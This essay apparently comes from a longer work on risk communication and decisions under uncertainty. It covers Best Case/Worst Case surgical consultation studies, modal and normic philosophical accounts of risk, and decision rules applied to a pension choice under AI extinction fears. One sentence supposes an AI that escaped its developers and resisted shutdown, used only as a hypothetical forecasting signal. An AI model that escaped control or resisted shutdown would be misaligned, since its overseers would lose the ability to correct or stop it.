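*Communication Frameworks for Palliative Surgical Consultations* (Blumenthaler, Robinson and colleagues, 2023) compared Best Case/Worst Case with the usual discussion of risks and benefits. In a randomised, double-blind study, 58 people with advanced cancer watched two videos of a surgeon discussing treatment with a patient, one for each method. Twenty-two participants preferred the surgeon in the Best Case/Worst Case video, 21 preferred the surgeon in the risks and benefits video, and 15 had no preference.

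Participants rated the surgeon who told the stories slightly higher for listening (4.6 against 4.3) and trustworthiness (4.3 against 4.0), though both differences were barely statistically significant. People who trusted the medical profession less were more likely to prefer the stories, perhaps because they value hearing the worst case from someone they suspect might hide it.

The participants were 56 years old on average, younger than most of the patients the method is meant for, and they were judging someone else's consultation. Still, this null result makes it hard to argue that seriously ill people generally prefer stories to a list of risks.

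### Eight trauma centres

The largest body of evidence concerns the intensive care version. In *Best Case/Worst Case Communication Tool for Trauma Intensive Care Units*, Fritz, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) examined how well eight major US trauma centres put it into practice. They asked staff to use it with patients aged 50 or over who were likely to spend at least three days in intensive care. They estimate that it reached 1,354 of 1,849 eligible patients (73%).

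A patient counted as "reached" if they had an up-to-date sheet, but a completed sheet did not guarantee a conversation. One centre had a sheet for every eligible patient in every audit but scored 5 out of 10 for sharing the stories with families. Only one of the eight centres scored above 6.

In interviews, 48 clinicians said that families who had watched the best case get worse day by day were less shocked when staff raised decisions such as whether to cut a breathing hole in the patient's neck. They also said that nurses could answer relatives' questions after the senior doctor had left, because the doctor's view was on the sheet. Fritz and colleagues did not interview the families, so the study reports only clinicians' impressions of how families felt.

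Some of the clinicians also worried that a worsening best case would dishearten families, or that a worst case would needlessly frighten patients who were recovering well. Others feared that relatives would treat a written best case as a promise and hold the hospital liable if it did not come true.

Staff said the daily update took only one or two minutes per patient, but they skipped it when the ward was busy. One doctor with 21 patients told the team to skip it that day. After 12 months, seven of the eight centres had stopped using the sheet, although four of those seven reported that staff still used the phrases "best case" and "worst case" with families.

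### The trial without published results

The same eight centres are taking part in a randomised trial, described in a protocol by Stalter and colleagues. The trial uses a stepped-wedge design, in which every centre eventually adopts the method, but at a randomly assigned time. All the centres give their usual care in the first of six three-month periods. In each of the next four periods, two more centres train their staff and use the method from then on. Researchers can therefore compare centres that have adopted the method with those that have not, and compare each centre's results before and after adoption.

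UC Davis' *A Randomized Clinical Trial of Scenario Planning for Older Adults* gives a planned enrollment of 4,500 patients, 1,500 relatives and up to 1,600 clinicians. The main outcome is how relatives rate the quality of communication five to seven days after the patient's admission. The researchers are also measuring clinicians' moral distress and how long patients stay in intensive care.

The researchers do not appear to have published the main results yet. In May 2026 the registry entry, *A Communication Tool to Improve Communication in the ICU*, still listed the trial as active. It gave August 2025 as the completion date for the main measurements and December 2026 for the whole study.

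If the forthcoming results show no improvement for relatives, it will be hard to tell whether the stories do not help or nobody told them to the relatives. Stalter and colleagues planned extra measures, including rewarding staff with cookies, at centres where staff used the sheet for fewer than 80% of eligible patients. Fritz and colleagues report that five of the eight centres averaged less than that.

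Even a clear success would not show that families understood what was likely to happen, because none of the three outcomes measures this. A relative can be very satisfied with a conversation and still have misunderstood it.

### "Most likely" is a probability judgement

The method avoids percentages but still relies on probability. BiotechHunter's *A Communication Tool to Assist Older Adults Facing Dialysis Choices* describes the kidney specialist's stories as combining clinical experience with the "translation of probabilistic information". Whoever places the oval must first judge what usually happens.

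"Most likely" is also ambiguous. In the invented figures for the woman of 84, 40 out of 100 similar patients moved to a nursing home. That makes it the most likely of the three outcomes, but she would still have a 60% chance of either going home or dying in hospital. A listener could easily take "most likely" to mean "more likely than not".

Surgeons using the same records can choose different most likely cases, depending on how they divide the outcomes. Suppose that 20 of the 40 nursing home patients kept a clear mind and 20 became confused. If a surgeon treats these as two different stories, death in hospital becomes the most likely one, at 35%. A surgeon who instead combines everyone who left hospital alive will say that the patient will most likely survive, at 65%.

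The star and the box don't show how likely their outcomes are. If the woman would accept the operation for at least a 10% chance of going home, she should have it when the chance is 25% and refuse it when the chance is 2%, but the star looks the same in both cases. In the first case, the surgeon could write "about 1 in 4" beside the star.

### Choosing the best and worst cases

The doctor has to decide how extreme the best and worst cases should be, because a better or worse outcome is nearly always possible. Schwarze's group asks for plausible outcomes, which rules out miracles, but a best case that happens to one patient in five and one that happens to one in 200 could both count as plausible.

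Some clinicians at the trauma centres misunderstood "best" and wrote that the best case was for the family to agree to comfort care, which was their own opinion of what should happen. The trainers explained that the best case is the most favourable plausible result of the patient's current treatment. The mistake shows how easily clinicians can slip a recommendation into a story they are supposed to tell before making one.

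The designers also object to overtreatment at the end of life. Stalter and colleagues write that it prolongs dying and adds $44 billion a year to US healthcare costs, and they hope the method will reduce unwanted procedures. There is evidence behind this concern. In one study that Caton and colleagues cite, 77% of kidney patients disagreed with their specialist about their prognosis, which suggests that most overestimated their chance of survival. But a doctor who expects patients to be too hopeful may choose darker stories to compensate, and a patient who was already realistic would then become too pessimistic.

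### When the worst case takes over

Someone who always chooses the treatment with the less terrible worst case is following a rule called maximin. The best and most likely cases, drawn as stars and ovals, don't affect that person's choice. The drawing offers some protection because it includes a worst case for each treatment, whereas a patient who hears only about dying on a breathing machine may refuse the operation without considering how she would die otherwise.

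Birch gives an example of experts who focused too much on one set of bad outcomes. In early March 2020 the British government's scientific advisers favoured only some of the available measures against COVID-19. They feared that suppressing the virus completely in spring would lead to a disastrous wave in autumn, once the measures ended. Birch points out that this reasoning depends on several pessimistic assumptions, including that no vaccine would arrive soon enough and that changes in people's behaviour would not last.

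The advisers switched to aggressive suppression in the middle of the month. According to later modelling, the total number of people infected in England rose from between 20,000 and 28,000 on March 2 to around two million by March 23, when the national lockdown began.

Birch concludes that the advisers' major mistake was relying too heavily on a particular set of "reasonable worst-case" assumptions, not simply a lack of caution. Planning for a bad future made them give too little weight to better ones, in which holding the virus back for longer would have been worthwhile. Birch would keep worst cases in emergency planning but give them a smaller role. A doctor could do the same by describing the worst case and then asking what would have to go wrong for it to happen.

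### Technologies with no past cases

The oval, which marks the most likely case, is the hardest part of the method to use for advanced AI. A surgeon places it by remembering earlier patients, but nobody has seen what happens after someone builds superintelligence. An AI researcher's oval would show their own degree of belief. It would probably look more certain than Hubinger's "more than 10%", because an oval doesn't show how uncertain the researcher was.

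If the researcher left out the oval, as intensive care teams do on most days, the line would show only human extinction at one end and perhaps, as in Bostrom's calculation, centuries of healthy life at the other. That range is so wide that it hardly narrows down what to expect. In medicine, past cases make the best, worst and most likely cases all informative.

Comparing options carries over better. A 35-year-old deciding whether to keep paying into a pension cannot choose whether companies build superintelligence, so extinction belongs at the bottom of both lines, with the pension and without it. Extinction is therefore a poor reason to call either choice safer. The choice matters most in the stories where this person reaches old age in a world where people still need savings. Deciding how much those stories should count still requires at least a rough idea of how likely they are.

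An AI researcher could also use the moving star, by saying in advance which events would make the best case better or worse, such as a reliable way to control systems more capable than people, or an AI that escaped its developers and resisted attempts to shut it down. The listener could then follow the news as a family follows the sheet on the wall, without needing a percentage. But while a doctor knows from other patients how far pneumonia should move the star, two AI researchers could watch the same escape and disagree about whether to move it slightly or all the way down.

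## Philosophical accounts on which risk is not probability

A surgeon who says what would have to go wrong for the worst case to happen is describing its causes, not its probability. Psychologists who study such descriptions usually treat the probability as the right answer and any departure from it as an error. Some philosophers disagree, because they think "it could easily happen" or "something would have to go badly wrong" can be true of one event and false of another that is equally probable.

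These philosophers keep the question simple by comparing equally bad events. On what they call the probabilistic account, the riskier event is the one that is more probable given the evidence.

### Two bombs with the same odds

The philosopher Duncan Pritchard argued against the probabilistic account in *Risk* (2015), using an example of two imaginary bombs. *Varieties of Risk* (Ebert, Smith and Durbach, 2020) restates the example. Each bomb is hidden in a crowded area where nobody can find it in time.

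The lottery bomb explodes only if six particular numbers between 1 and 49 come up in the next national lottery draw, which has a chance of about 1 in 14 million. The coincidence bomb explodes only if three things happen: the weakest horse in the Grand National wins by at least ten furlongs (two kilometres), the worst football team left in the FA Cup beats the best by at least ten goals, and the Queen spontaneously speaks a complete sentence of Polish in her next public speech. Pritchard stipulates that the chance of all three happening is also 1 in 14 million, but considers the lottery bomb "clearly far more risky".

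On Pritchard's modal account, an event is riskier when less would have to change for it to happen. The lottery bomb would go off if a few coloured balls fell differently, while the coincidence bomb would require large changes involving a horse, a football team and the Queen. Philosophers describe this with "possible worlds", which are complete ways things could have been. The risk of an event depends on how similar our world is to the most similar world in which the event happens. The number of other worlds containing the event doesn't matter, so this kind of risk can differ from probability.

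*In defence of the modal account of legal risk* (Pritchard, 2022) gives the example of a nuclear power station whose safety system has no back-up. A disaster there may be an easy possibility even though the system is very unlikely to fail. Adding a back-up makes the disaster more remote, because two things must then go wrong.

Back-ups also make a disaster less probable, so both accounts favour them. The accounts differ when the probabilities are equal. Suppose one station relies on a single system that fails 1 time in 100 million, and another has two independent systems that each fail 1 time in 10,000. The probability of disaster is the same, but on Pritchard's account the station with one system is presumably riskier. An engineer might prefer two systems anyway, because a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 is much easier to check than one of 1 in 100 million.

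Most people do not share Pritchard's judgement about the bombs. Ebert and colleagues asked 105 British people which bomb they would rather face. Fifty-five chose the coincidence bomb, 17 chose the lottery bomb and 33 had no preference. But when asked about the risk of an explosion, a majority said it was the same for both bombs, and only about one in three said it was higher for the lottery bomb. Even among those who preferred the coincidence bomb, 38% called the risks equal.

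The minority may also have doubted the stated odds. A bookmaker quoted Ebert and colleagues odds of 5,000 to 1 for a ten-goal cup upset much like Pritchard's. Three independent events at about those odds would all happen about once in 125 billion tries, and anyone who suspected this should fear the lottery bomb more on the probabilistic account too. Smith (2026) replies in *Privileged worlds, additivity and maximal risk* that one can simply imagine a lottery big enough for the odds to match. Ebert and colleagues had left open whether people's judgements would stay the same after such a change.

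### The wall that may contain asbestos

On the modal account, anything that is actually the case has the highest possible risk, because no world is more similar to ours than ours is to itself. Ebert and colleagues illustrate the problem with someone about to drill into a wall in a 1970s house in Western Australia. If the wall contains asbestos, the risk that it does is at its maximum. In *Reverse-Engineering Risk*, O'Sullivan and Mace (2024) add a neighbour with the same evidence about a similar wall. If only one wall contains asbestos, the two neighbours face different risks on the modal account, although they should take the same precautions.

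Pritchard replies by distinguishing the actual risk from a reasonable assessment of it. People with limited information can reasonably judge a risk to be low and still be wrong, as they can about any objective fact.

Martin Smith, one of Ebert's co-authors, is not satisfied by this. As O'Sullivan and Mace explain his reply, a low modal risk of asbestos implies that the wall contains none. The person with the drill therefore cannot reasonably call the risk low unless they can judge that the wall has no asbestos, and someone who could judge that would hardly need to ask about the risk. This seems right, and it makes the modal account a poor basis for advice, since people usually ask about a risk because they do not know whether the harm will happen.

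### Whether it would need explaining

Ebert, Smith and Durbach propose a different account, which they call normic. On this account, an event is risky to the degree that it would be normal for it to happen, given the evidence. An event is normal if it would need no special explanation.

An event is "normal" in this sense if it needs no special explanation, even if it is rare. Any particular set of six lottery numbers is extremely improbable, but if it comes up, nobody needs to explain why it came up instead of another set. If a car fails to start, there must be a reason, such as a dead battery. A driver who says "that's not normal" means that something must explain the failure, not just that it seldom happens.

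The normic account gives the same result as Pritchard's for the bombs, because a ten-goal upset or a sentence of Polish from the Queen would need explaining. But it doesn't make every event that actually happens as risky as possible, since some of those events are abnormal. O'Sullivan and Mace give two everyday cases on which the accounts differ. In one, a woman leaves work on time for a reliable train but, unknown to her partner, misses it. In the other, a lactose-intolerant person eats a cheese sandwich, not knowing that the cheese is vegan. The table gives the probabilities that the evidence would suggest.

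| Event | Probability | Modal risk | Normic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lottery bomb explodes | 1 in 14 million | High | High |
| The coincidence bomb explodes | 1 in 14 million, as stipulated | Low | Low |
| The woman has missed her train | Low | Highest possible, because she has | Low |
| The sandwich causes a stomach ache | High | Low, because it contains no lactose | High |

Smith imagines a large pile of revolvers with one bullet among them. Someone picks a revolver at random, spins the cylinder, aims it at an innocent person's head and starts to squeeze the trigger. With a million six-chamber revolvers, the chance of death is 1 in 6 million, perhaps no higher than in everyday activities such as driving. Yet Smith thinks it would be permissible to use force to stop the gunman. The bullet has to be in some chamber, and finding it in the one that would kill the victim would need no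 more explanation than finding it in any other.

The probabilistic account can explain much of this reaction too. Driving gets people where they want to go, while the gunman gains nothing that could justify even a tiny risk to someone else. Aiming a gun at a stranger's head also shows contempt for that person. The example would be better evidence for the normic account if the gunman had a good reason to pull the trigger and people still objected as strongly.

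### What a story of causes can show

If normic risk exists, a story about how a harm could happen is evidence about the risk itself, not just a rough guide to the harm's probability. "It could easily happen" is true if an ordinary sequence of events leads to the harm, and "something would have to go badly wrong" is true if every route to the harm includes at least one step that would need explaining.

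Ebert and colleagues suggest that trying to imagine how an event could come about may be the proper method for judging normic risk. Psychologists usually treat such imagining as an imperfect shortcut to a probability. The suggestion applies to imagining how and why something could occur, not merely picturing it. A driver learns nothing about normic risk from a photograph of a wrecked car, but may learn a lot from an account of how a short delay and a moment's inattention led to the crash. The account is informative only if the steps really are unremarkable, and a skilful writer can make a strange step seem ordinary.

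Legal cases show why the kind of evidence might matter. *A unified theory of risk* (Hirvelä and Paterson, 2024) describes a pedestrian injured by a bus. In one version, the only evidence is that the Blue Bus Company owns 75% of the buses on the street. In the other, the companies have equal shares of the traffic, and the pedestrian testifies that a Blue Bus hit her, but such testimony is only 75% reliable. On this evidence, a Blue Bus is equally likely to have hit her in both versions, yet many people think a court could hold the company liable only on the testimony. If the testimony is false, something must explain why, such as bad light or a lie, whereas no such explanation is needed if the bus in the first version belonged to another company.

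The conjunction fallacy that Tversky and Kahneman found is still an error on both accounts. A Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a diplomatic break can't be closer or more normal than a diplomatic break with or without an invasion, because every world that contains both events contains the break.

Adding detail to a description usually lowers its probability, but it need not lower the normic risk. Smith considers a complete description of everything the evidence leaves open, in which everything turns out in an ordinary way. The details are extremely unlikely to all be correct, but none of them would be surprising, so the normic risk is not low. A long, mundane story can therefore describe a serious normic risk even though it will almost certainly not come true as told.

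### Ranking possibilities

It is hard to say how close or how normal a possibility is. *Uncertainty, Change, and Three Accounts of Risk* argues that defining abnormal events as those that need a special explanation doesn't remove the difficulty, because someone must then rank the explanations. In an abnormal situation, an abnormal event may need no explanation. Accounts of risk based on closeness or normality also require people to compare an outcome with other possibilities, whereas a probability estimate needs only the outcome's own probability, or a range for it.

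Pritchard answers that people without full information can still use the modal account to work out what to look for. Someone assessing a nuclear power station should find out whether earthquakes or extreme weather could disable the safety systems, and add safeguards that make a disaster more remote. This advice is useful, but it doesn't provide a way to rank risks.

Smith puts numbers on normic risk by arranging the possible worlds that fit the evidence in nested spheres, with the most normal worlds in the smallest sphere and less normal ones added in each larger sphere. An event's score is the number of spheres in which it happens in every world, minus the number in which it happens in none. An event that first appears in the third sphere scores −2, because it happens in no world in the first two. An event that happens in every world of the first two spheres, but only some worlds of the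 third, scores +2.

An event that happens in some but not all of the most normal worlds scores 0. For example, rain scores 0 for someone who has just woken up behind closed curtains. It scores above 0 once they hear drops on the glass and find a soaked umbrella by the door, because a dry morning would then need explaining.

This scale addresses Hirvelä and Paterson's complaint that the original version made heads and tails both maximally risky results of a coin toss. Both now score 0. Smith still regards a 0 as a high risk if the outcome is a death, as a probability of 0.5 would be. The scale doesn't show how much riskier one thing is than another, since a score of −4 does not mean half the risk of −2.

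*Uncertainty, Change, and Three Accounts of Risk* also applies the modal account to disruptive technologies such as AI. It argues that because a world transformed by technology would be very unlike ours, the modal account makes such a transformation low-risk by definition. People worried about AI safety would hardly accept that. The objection seems hasty, because Pritchard measures how much must change for an event to happen, not how much changes afterwards. The lottery bomb would devastate a city, but only a few balls have to fall differently to set it off. The objection does show that anyone using the account must distinguish the size of an event's cause from the size of its effect.

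### When the rarer event counts as riskier

Ebert and colleagues invented a third bomb to test their own account. It explodes if six particular numbers between 1 and 99 come up, a roughly 1 in a billion chance. The winning numbers would need no more explanation than before, so on both the modal and normic accounts this bomb is exactly as risky as the original lottery bomb. On both accounts it is also riskier than the coincidence bomb, although it is about 70 times less likely to explode.

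Hirvelä and Paterson find the same problem in nature. On both accounts, a given atom of uranium-238 is at high risk of decaying within a year, because the decay would be spontaneous and normal, even though the chance is only one in several billion.

Ebert and colleagues concede that the normic account cannot do everything people need from an idea of risk. They favour pluralism, the view that probabilistic and normic risk are both legitimate kinds of risk and that people's ordinary use of the word mixes them. On this view, someone who fears the lottery bomb more may be judging normic risk correctly rather than misjudging a probability.

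Hirvelä and Paterson ask which kind of risk a person should use for a given decision, and how to combine the two when a danger involves both. Ebert and colleagues leave the choice of standard for later work. O'Sullivan and Mace argue that the concept of risk exists to help people reduce harm when they are uncertain, and that it takes different forms in different contexts to do so. Without a rule for choosing between the forms, a speaker could pick whichever makes a danger sound larger or smaller.

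### Small risks that add up

Suppose someone can be late for work only if the car breaks down or there is a traffic jam, and the risk of each is low. It seems natural to conclude that the risk of being late is also low, an inference Ebert and colleagues call checklist reasoning. It is valid on the modal and normic accounts, because the closest or most normal world in which the person is late must include a breakdown or a jam. The overall risk is therefore the higher of the two risks, not their sum.

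Ebert and colleagues point out that criminal courts reason this way. To convict someone of theft, a court may have to find that the defendant took the property, meant to keep it and had no permission. It applies the standard of proof to each point separately. If each finding had an independent 5% chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. On the probabilistic account, the court could be confident of every point and still run a substantial risk of convicting an innocent person. Ebert and colleagues accept that the practice may need reform, but think it gives a reason to consider other kinds of risk.

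Hirvelä and Paterson reply with two bets on a die. Jani must buy a Big Mac if it lands on 6, and Leinonen must buy one if it lands on 5 or 6. Leinonen is clearly at greater risk of losing, with a 1 in 3 chance rather than 1 in 6, but the modal and normic accounts make the bets equally risky. Smith's new scale helps only in part, because it ranks a bet that loses on every number above both of these but still scores each of them 0. Smith accepts that normic risks do not add up as probabilities do.

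This is a serious limitation for anyone asking about their own danger. Many unlikely causes can add up to a large risk, as the ten routes to extinction did, and a person cannot detect that risk by asking whether any one cause would be surprising.

Hirvelä and Paterson offer a theory in which risks can be added. They weight each possible world by its similarity to ours, then divide each weight by the total to get that world's share. In their example, five worlds have weights of 1, 0.7, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1, which total 3. An event that happens only in the worlds weighted 0.5 and 0.1 has a risk of 0.6/3, or 0.2. Smith objects that this is so similar to probability that it may have the same faults. The shares add up to 1, as probabilities do, so a theory that makes risks additive in this way may not capture the difference between the two bombs.

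### Paying more to avoid the easy possibility

*Uncertainty, Change, and Three Accounts of Risk* argues that people who acted on modal or normic risk would, over time, make the world worse. Suppose you must accept one of two risks, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000. The first could easily happen and would cost you $10,000. The second would need a strange chain of events and would cost you $11,000. If you accept the second because you treat it as the smaller risk, your expected loss is $11 instead of $10. Over 1,000 such choices, you would lose $1,000 more on average.

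The argument works against anyone who replaces probability altogether, but Smith does not propose that. In *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, Smith uses normic risk only to help determine which harms a person may leave out of a decision. Probability and value determine the rest of the decision. Someone following this approach would weigh both losses in the example in the usual way, unless the strange chain of events was abnormal enough to ignore. If it was, they could still choose the more expensive risk.

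## Making a personal decision without expected value

Smith's approach still relies on probabilities for most decisions, but several older decision rules use none. A person following them needs only a list of possible outcomes and a judgement of how good each would be. These rules might suit someone who has heard a lot about AI but no probability worth trusting.

### A pension and four futures

Suppose a 35-year-old woman pays into a pension and keeps hearing that AI may kill everyone. She could keep saving the same amount, save half as much, or stop, and she would spend the difference on travel and time with her family. She imagines four futures: an ordinary one, one in which she permanently loses her job to AI, one in which AI makes everything she needs very cheap, and one in which she dies before she can retire. The values in the table are invented. Higher is better, and each value covers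 her whole life, not just her old age.

| | Ordinary future | Lasting job loss | Abundance | Early death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep saving | 80 | 60 | 95 | 30 |
| Save half | 70 | 45 | 97 | 35 |
| Stop | 40 | 10 | 100 | 40 |

Savings matter most if she loses her job, in which case she would be 50 points worse off if she had stopped saving than if she had saved as before. If she dies early, she would have been better off spending the money, but only by 10 points, because an unspent pension is a small part of what is bad about dying young.

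### Choosing by the worst case

Maximin, the worst-case rule, is to choose the option whose lowest value is highest. The lowest values in the rows are 30 for keeping on, 35 for saving half and 10 for stopping, so under this rule she should save half.

Early death is the worst outcome of both keeping on and saving half, so maximin favours saving half only because it gives her a slightly bigger travel budget before an early death. That is a strange reason to choose it. Even if saving half were worth only 36 in the ordinary future instead of 70, maximin would still favour it. But if she left early death off her list, the worst cases would be 60, 45 and 10, and maximin would favour keeping on. With maximin, she doesn't have to estimate how likely an early death is, but her choice depends on whether she includes it.

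The economist John Harsanyi made a similar objection in 1975. In his example, a person in New York is offered a tedious job there and a much better one in Chicago, but would have to fly to take the better job. The plane might crash, so maximin rules out the Chicago job, however safe flying is. John Rawls, the philosopher who made the rule famous, thought it suited only unusual choices, in which people cannot judge the probabilities, care little about getting more than the guaranteed minimum, and could hardly accept the worst outcomes of the alternatives. The woman with the pension cares a great deal about the difference between 35 and 80, so her choice is not of this kind.

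### Choosing by regret

Minimax regret compares each option with the best one available in the same future. The shortfall is the regret, and the rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest.

| | Ordinary future | Lasting job loss | Abundance | Early death | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep saving | 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Save half | 10 | 15 | 3 | 5 | 15 |
| Stop | 40 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

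By this rule she should keep saving. That seems sensible, since she would lose little by saving for a retirement she never reached and a lot by reaching it with nothing. The case is stronger if regret means a feeling, because she may spend years regretting that she stopped saving if she is poor at 75, but would have little time to regret saving if she died at 45.

People who argue about AI and pensions often reason this way. In the forum discussion *Rational retirement plans*, a commenter objects to a plan that relies on superintelligence arriving within 20 years, because reaching retirement with no savings "sucks pretty badly". The commenter concludes that people who expect AI soon might save less but shouldn't stop saving. That conclusion already uses probability, because it gives less weight to futures that seem unlikely.

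A problem with minimax regret is that an option nobody would choose can change the answer. Suppose the woman could also borrow heavily and travel the world, with values of 10, 0, 100 and 48. Borrowing would be a disaster in most futures, with a largest regret of 70. But it is the best option if she dies early, so the regret of keeping on in that future rises from 10 to 18. Saving half still has a largest regret of 15, so under this rule she should now save half, though it is hard to see why a loan she would never take should make her save less.

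### Good enough, better safe, and too small to matter

Satisficing, an idea from the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon, means taking the first option that is good enough. If the woman insists on at least 50 in every future she lives through, only keeping on qualifies. If she insists on at least 35 in all four futures, only saving half does, and if she insists on 40, no option does. Satisficing saves effort when there are many options and searching takes a lot of time or money, as with houses or jobs. Here the three options are already in a table, so the result depends entirely on the standard she chooses, and she has no obvious way to choose it.

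Precaution means acting against a serious harm before the evidence is complete. It is a clear guide when only one option carries a serious harm, but here both do. She could save as a precaution against poverty, or spend as a precaution against dying without having enjoyed her life. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long made this objection to strong versions of the precautionary principle, arguing that they forbid every option, including doing nothing.

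She can partly get around this by asking which mistake would be easier to undo. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, notes that Americans can empty a retirement account in about a week for a penalty of 10% plus the tax due. After enough years, the tax advantages are worth more than the penalty. Saving is therefore easier to undo than spending, because someone who saves and then sees disaster coming can get most of the money back. The argument is weaker in countries where pension money is locked away for decades.

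People also ignore very small risks, as they must to carry on with daily life. But a person who accepts a 1 in 100,000 chance of death every day for ten years has a 3.6% chance of dying from it. Anyone who ignores small risks also needs a rough probability to know which risks are small.

After hearing from a trusted friend who knows the AI companies, a writer in The Point's *Dispatches from the present* comes to believe there is a "non-negligible chance" of extinction and asks what to do. The phrase means little more than that the risk is too big to ignore. By contrast, Allison Schrager (2026), in a column republished by Advisor Perspectives, calls extinction far less likely than other outcomes and "certainly not a possibility that should dictate anyone's retirement strategy". She may be right about retirement, but the low likelihood of extinction is a poor reason. The typical AI researcher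 in the 2023 survey put the chance at 5%, and few people would ignore a 5% chance of their house burning down. A better reason would be that a 5% chance of extinction is not enough to change the choice of retirement strategy.

### Finding the threshold

To see whether that is true, suppose only the ordinary future and early death are possible, and let p be the chance of early death. The expected values are:

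- Keep saving: 80(1 − p) + 30p = 80 − 50p
- Save half: 70(1 − p) + 35p = 70 − 35p
- Stop: 40(1 − p) + 40p = 40

Keeping on and saving half are equally good when 80 − 50p = 70 − 35p, which gives p = 10/15, or about 67%. Saving half and stopping are equally good when 70 − 35p = 40, which gives p = 30/35, or about 86%.

| Chance of early death | Keep saving | Save half | Stop | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
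| 10% | 75 | 66.5 | 40 | Keep saving |
| 50% | 55 | 52.5 | 40 | Keep saving |
| 75% | 42.5 | 43.75 | 40 | Save half |
| 90% | 35 | 38.5 | 40 | Stop |

She can find the lower threshold without algebra. If she halves her savings, she loses 10 points if she lives an ordinary life and gains 5 if she dies early, so halving them is worthwhile only if an early death is more than twice as likely as an ordinary life.

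She only needs to know which side of a threshold p is on. "Unlikely" is enough to settle that, since people on average take it to mean about 18%. "Likely" is too vague, because in the intelligence forecast that Mandel and Irwin tested, it meant 60% to 90%, and each of the three choices is best in some part of that range. A speaker could help her without giving a percentage by saying whether they think an early death is more than twice as likely as an ordinary life.

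The event and the period must also match the decision. The standfirst of The Irish Times column gives humans an almost 90% chance of still existing by 2030 and adds "Make the most of it", but the woman won't retire until the late 2050s. If the chance of extinction were 10% in each of the next three decades, the total chance would be 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. If she also had a 10% chance of dying of something else first, p would be about 34%. That is more than three times the figure in the headline, but only half the probability that would justify saving less.

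Nate Soares, the co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is much closer to the threshold. *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reports that he still has the workplace retirement account he opened at Google but stopped paying into it about ten years ago. Asked whether he saw more than a 50% chance that humans won't be around in ten years, he said that is how it looks to him. "More than 50%" could mean a 51% chance before retirement, which on the woman's values would still favour full saving, or a 90% chance, which would favour stopping.

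### The case for expected value

People can reject an expected-value calculation even when it gives a tidy answer. One argument for accepting it is that people whose beliefs and choices don't fit together can lose money whatever happens. Suppose someone would pay $60 for a ticket that pays $100 if AI replaces their job within five years, and another $60 for a ticket that pays $100 if it doesn't. They would spend $120 and get back $100 either way. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used bets like these in the 1920s and 1930s to argue that degrees of belief should follow the rules of probability.

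In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person can rank all gambles, ranks them consistently, and meets two further conditions, there is a scale of value on which that person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected value. One of those two conditions is that a part shared by two gambles doesn't affect which one the person prefers. The person doesn't have to do any arithmetic. But consistency is a weak demand, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% and someone who puts it at 99% can both be consistent.

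Another argument is that people can't avoid probabilities by refusing to state them. If the woman accepts the values in her table and keeps saving, she is acting as if the chance of early death were below 67%. If she saves half because she follows maximin, she is acting as if it were between 67% and 86%, at least leaving aside the other two futures. If she finds that range absurd, she has a good reason to distrust maximin.

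Critics have used the same reasoning to question whether AI pessimists are sincere. *You can't really bet on doom* quotes the psychologist Paul Bloom, who asked a man worried about extinction whether he saved for retirement and for his children's education. The man avoided the questions, and Bloom suspected that the man's views had no effect on how he lived. The economists Bryan Caplan and Tyler Cowen have also challenged pessimists to back their views with money.

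The inference is much weaker than it looks, because someone with the woman's values could save in full while believing in a 60% chance of early death. Mowshowitz also points out that people need far less certainty to campaign about a danger than to bet their finances on it. Someone who took out a loan due in 2033, and meant to repay it if the world was still there, would have to start preparing now and would gain little.

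### The case against it

Calculating expected value requires a complete list of outcomes, and the woman's four futures may not be the right ones. People even disagree about how to rank her choices under "abundance". In *Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI*, John-Clark Levin (2026) advises people to "take the Italy trip". He defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that is at least as good as educated people at every measurable cognitive task. He argues that if AGI goes well, people will be so much richer that today's savings will add little, and if it goes badly, they may be dead. He concludes that people in their thirties or younger will usually do better to spend a dollar now than after 2050.

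A commenter on Levin's post draws the opposite conclusion from the same future, arguing that saving would be far better than going to Italy if $1,000 invested today became $1 million by 2040 and there were wonderful new things to buy. Levin replies that few people have investments with such a high expected return, that governments would probably limit what great wealth could buy, and that time would become scarcer than money. This is persuasive about the most extreme returns, but neither of them has evidence about such an economy. A woman who is unsure whether her savings would be worth nothing or a fortune can't resolve that uncertainty by assigning a probability to "abundance".

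The inputs are also invented, and not only in this example. Jacob Tsimerman, co-author of the taxonomy of omnicide stories, won a Fields Medal in 2026 and immediately announced that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety. In support of him, Gowers calculates that if mathematicians could reduce the chance of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. The world's population is well known, but nobody has measured the 0.1%. Tsimerman also saw little future for the kind of mathematics he enjoyed, and that reason for leaving doesn't depend on the calculation.

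Different values can move a threshold a lot. Economists commonly assume that 1% more spending is worth the same to a person whether they are rich or poor. Suppose that on this assumption the woman's best plan, without any danger from AI, is to save 10% of her income. She should then prefer saving 5% to saving 10% once the chance of early death passes about 30%, rather than 67%. If she could choose any amount, she would save about 9.1% of her income at a 10% chance of early death and about 5.3% at a 50% chance. Her three options were too far apart to show these small adjustments. Under both sets of values, someone with a 10% credence should still carry on much as before, but the best choice for someone at 50% depends on which set they hold.

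Another objection is that expected value is an average, and a person has only one life. An insurer that takes thousands of similar gambles will end up near the average, but the woman will retire at most once. The usual reply is that the values can include her fear of a bad outcome, so no averaging over many lives is needed. This is fair, but the difficulty then lies in choosing the values. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which calculates how much extinction risk a society should accept for faster growth, found the answer "extremely sensitive" to how strongly people dislike risk. Bostrom's threshold for launching superintelligence also depended on such choices.

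### Deciding by a story

In *Radical Uncertainty* (2020), the economist John Kay and Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, reject expected-value calculations for most large decisions. They distinguish uncertainty that people can resolve by looking something up or counting frequencies from radical uncertainty, in which people can't list what might happen. Probabilities suit games and insurance, where the rules are known and stable. For everything else, they recommend starting with the question "What is going on here?"

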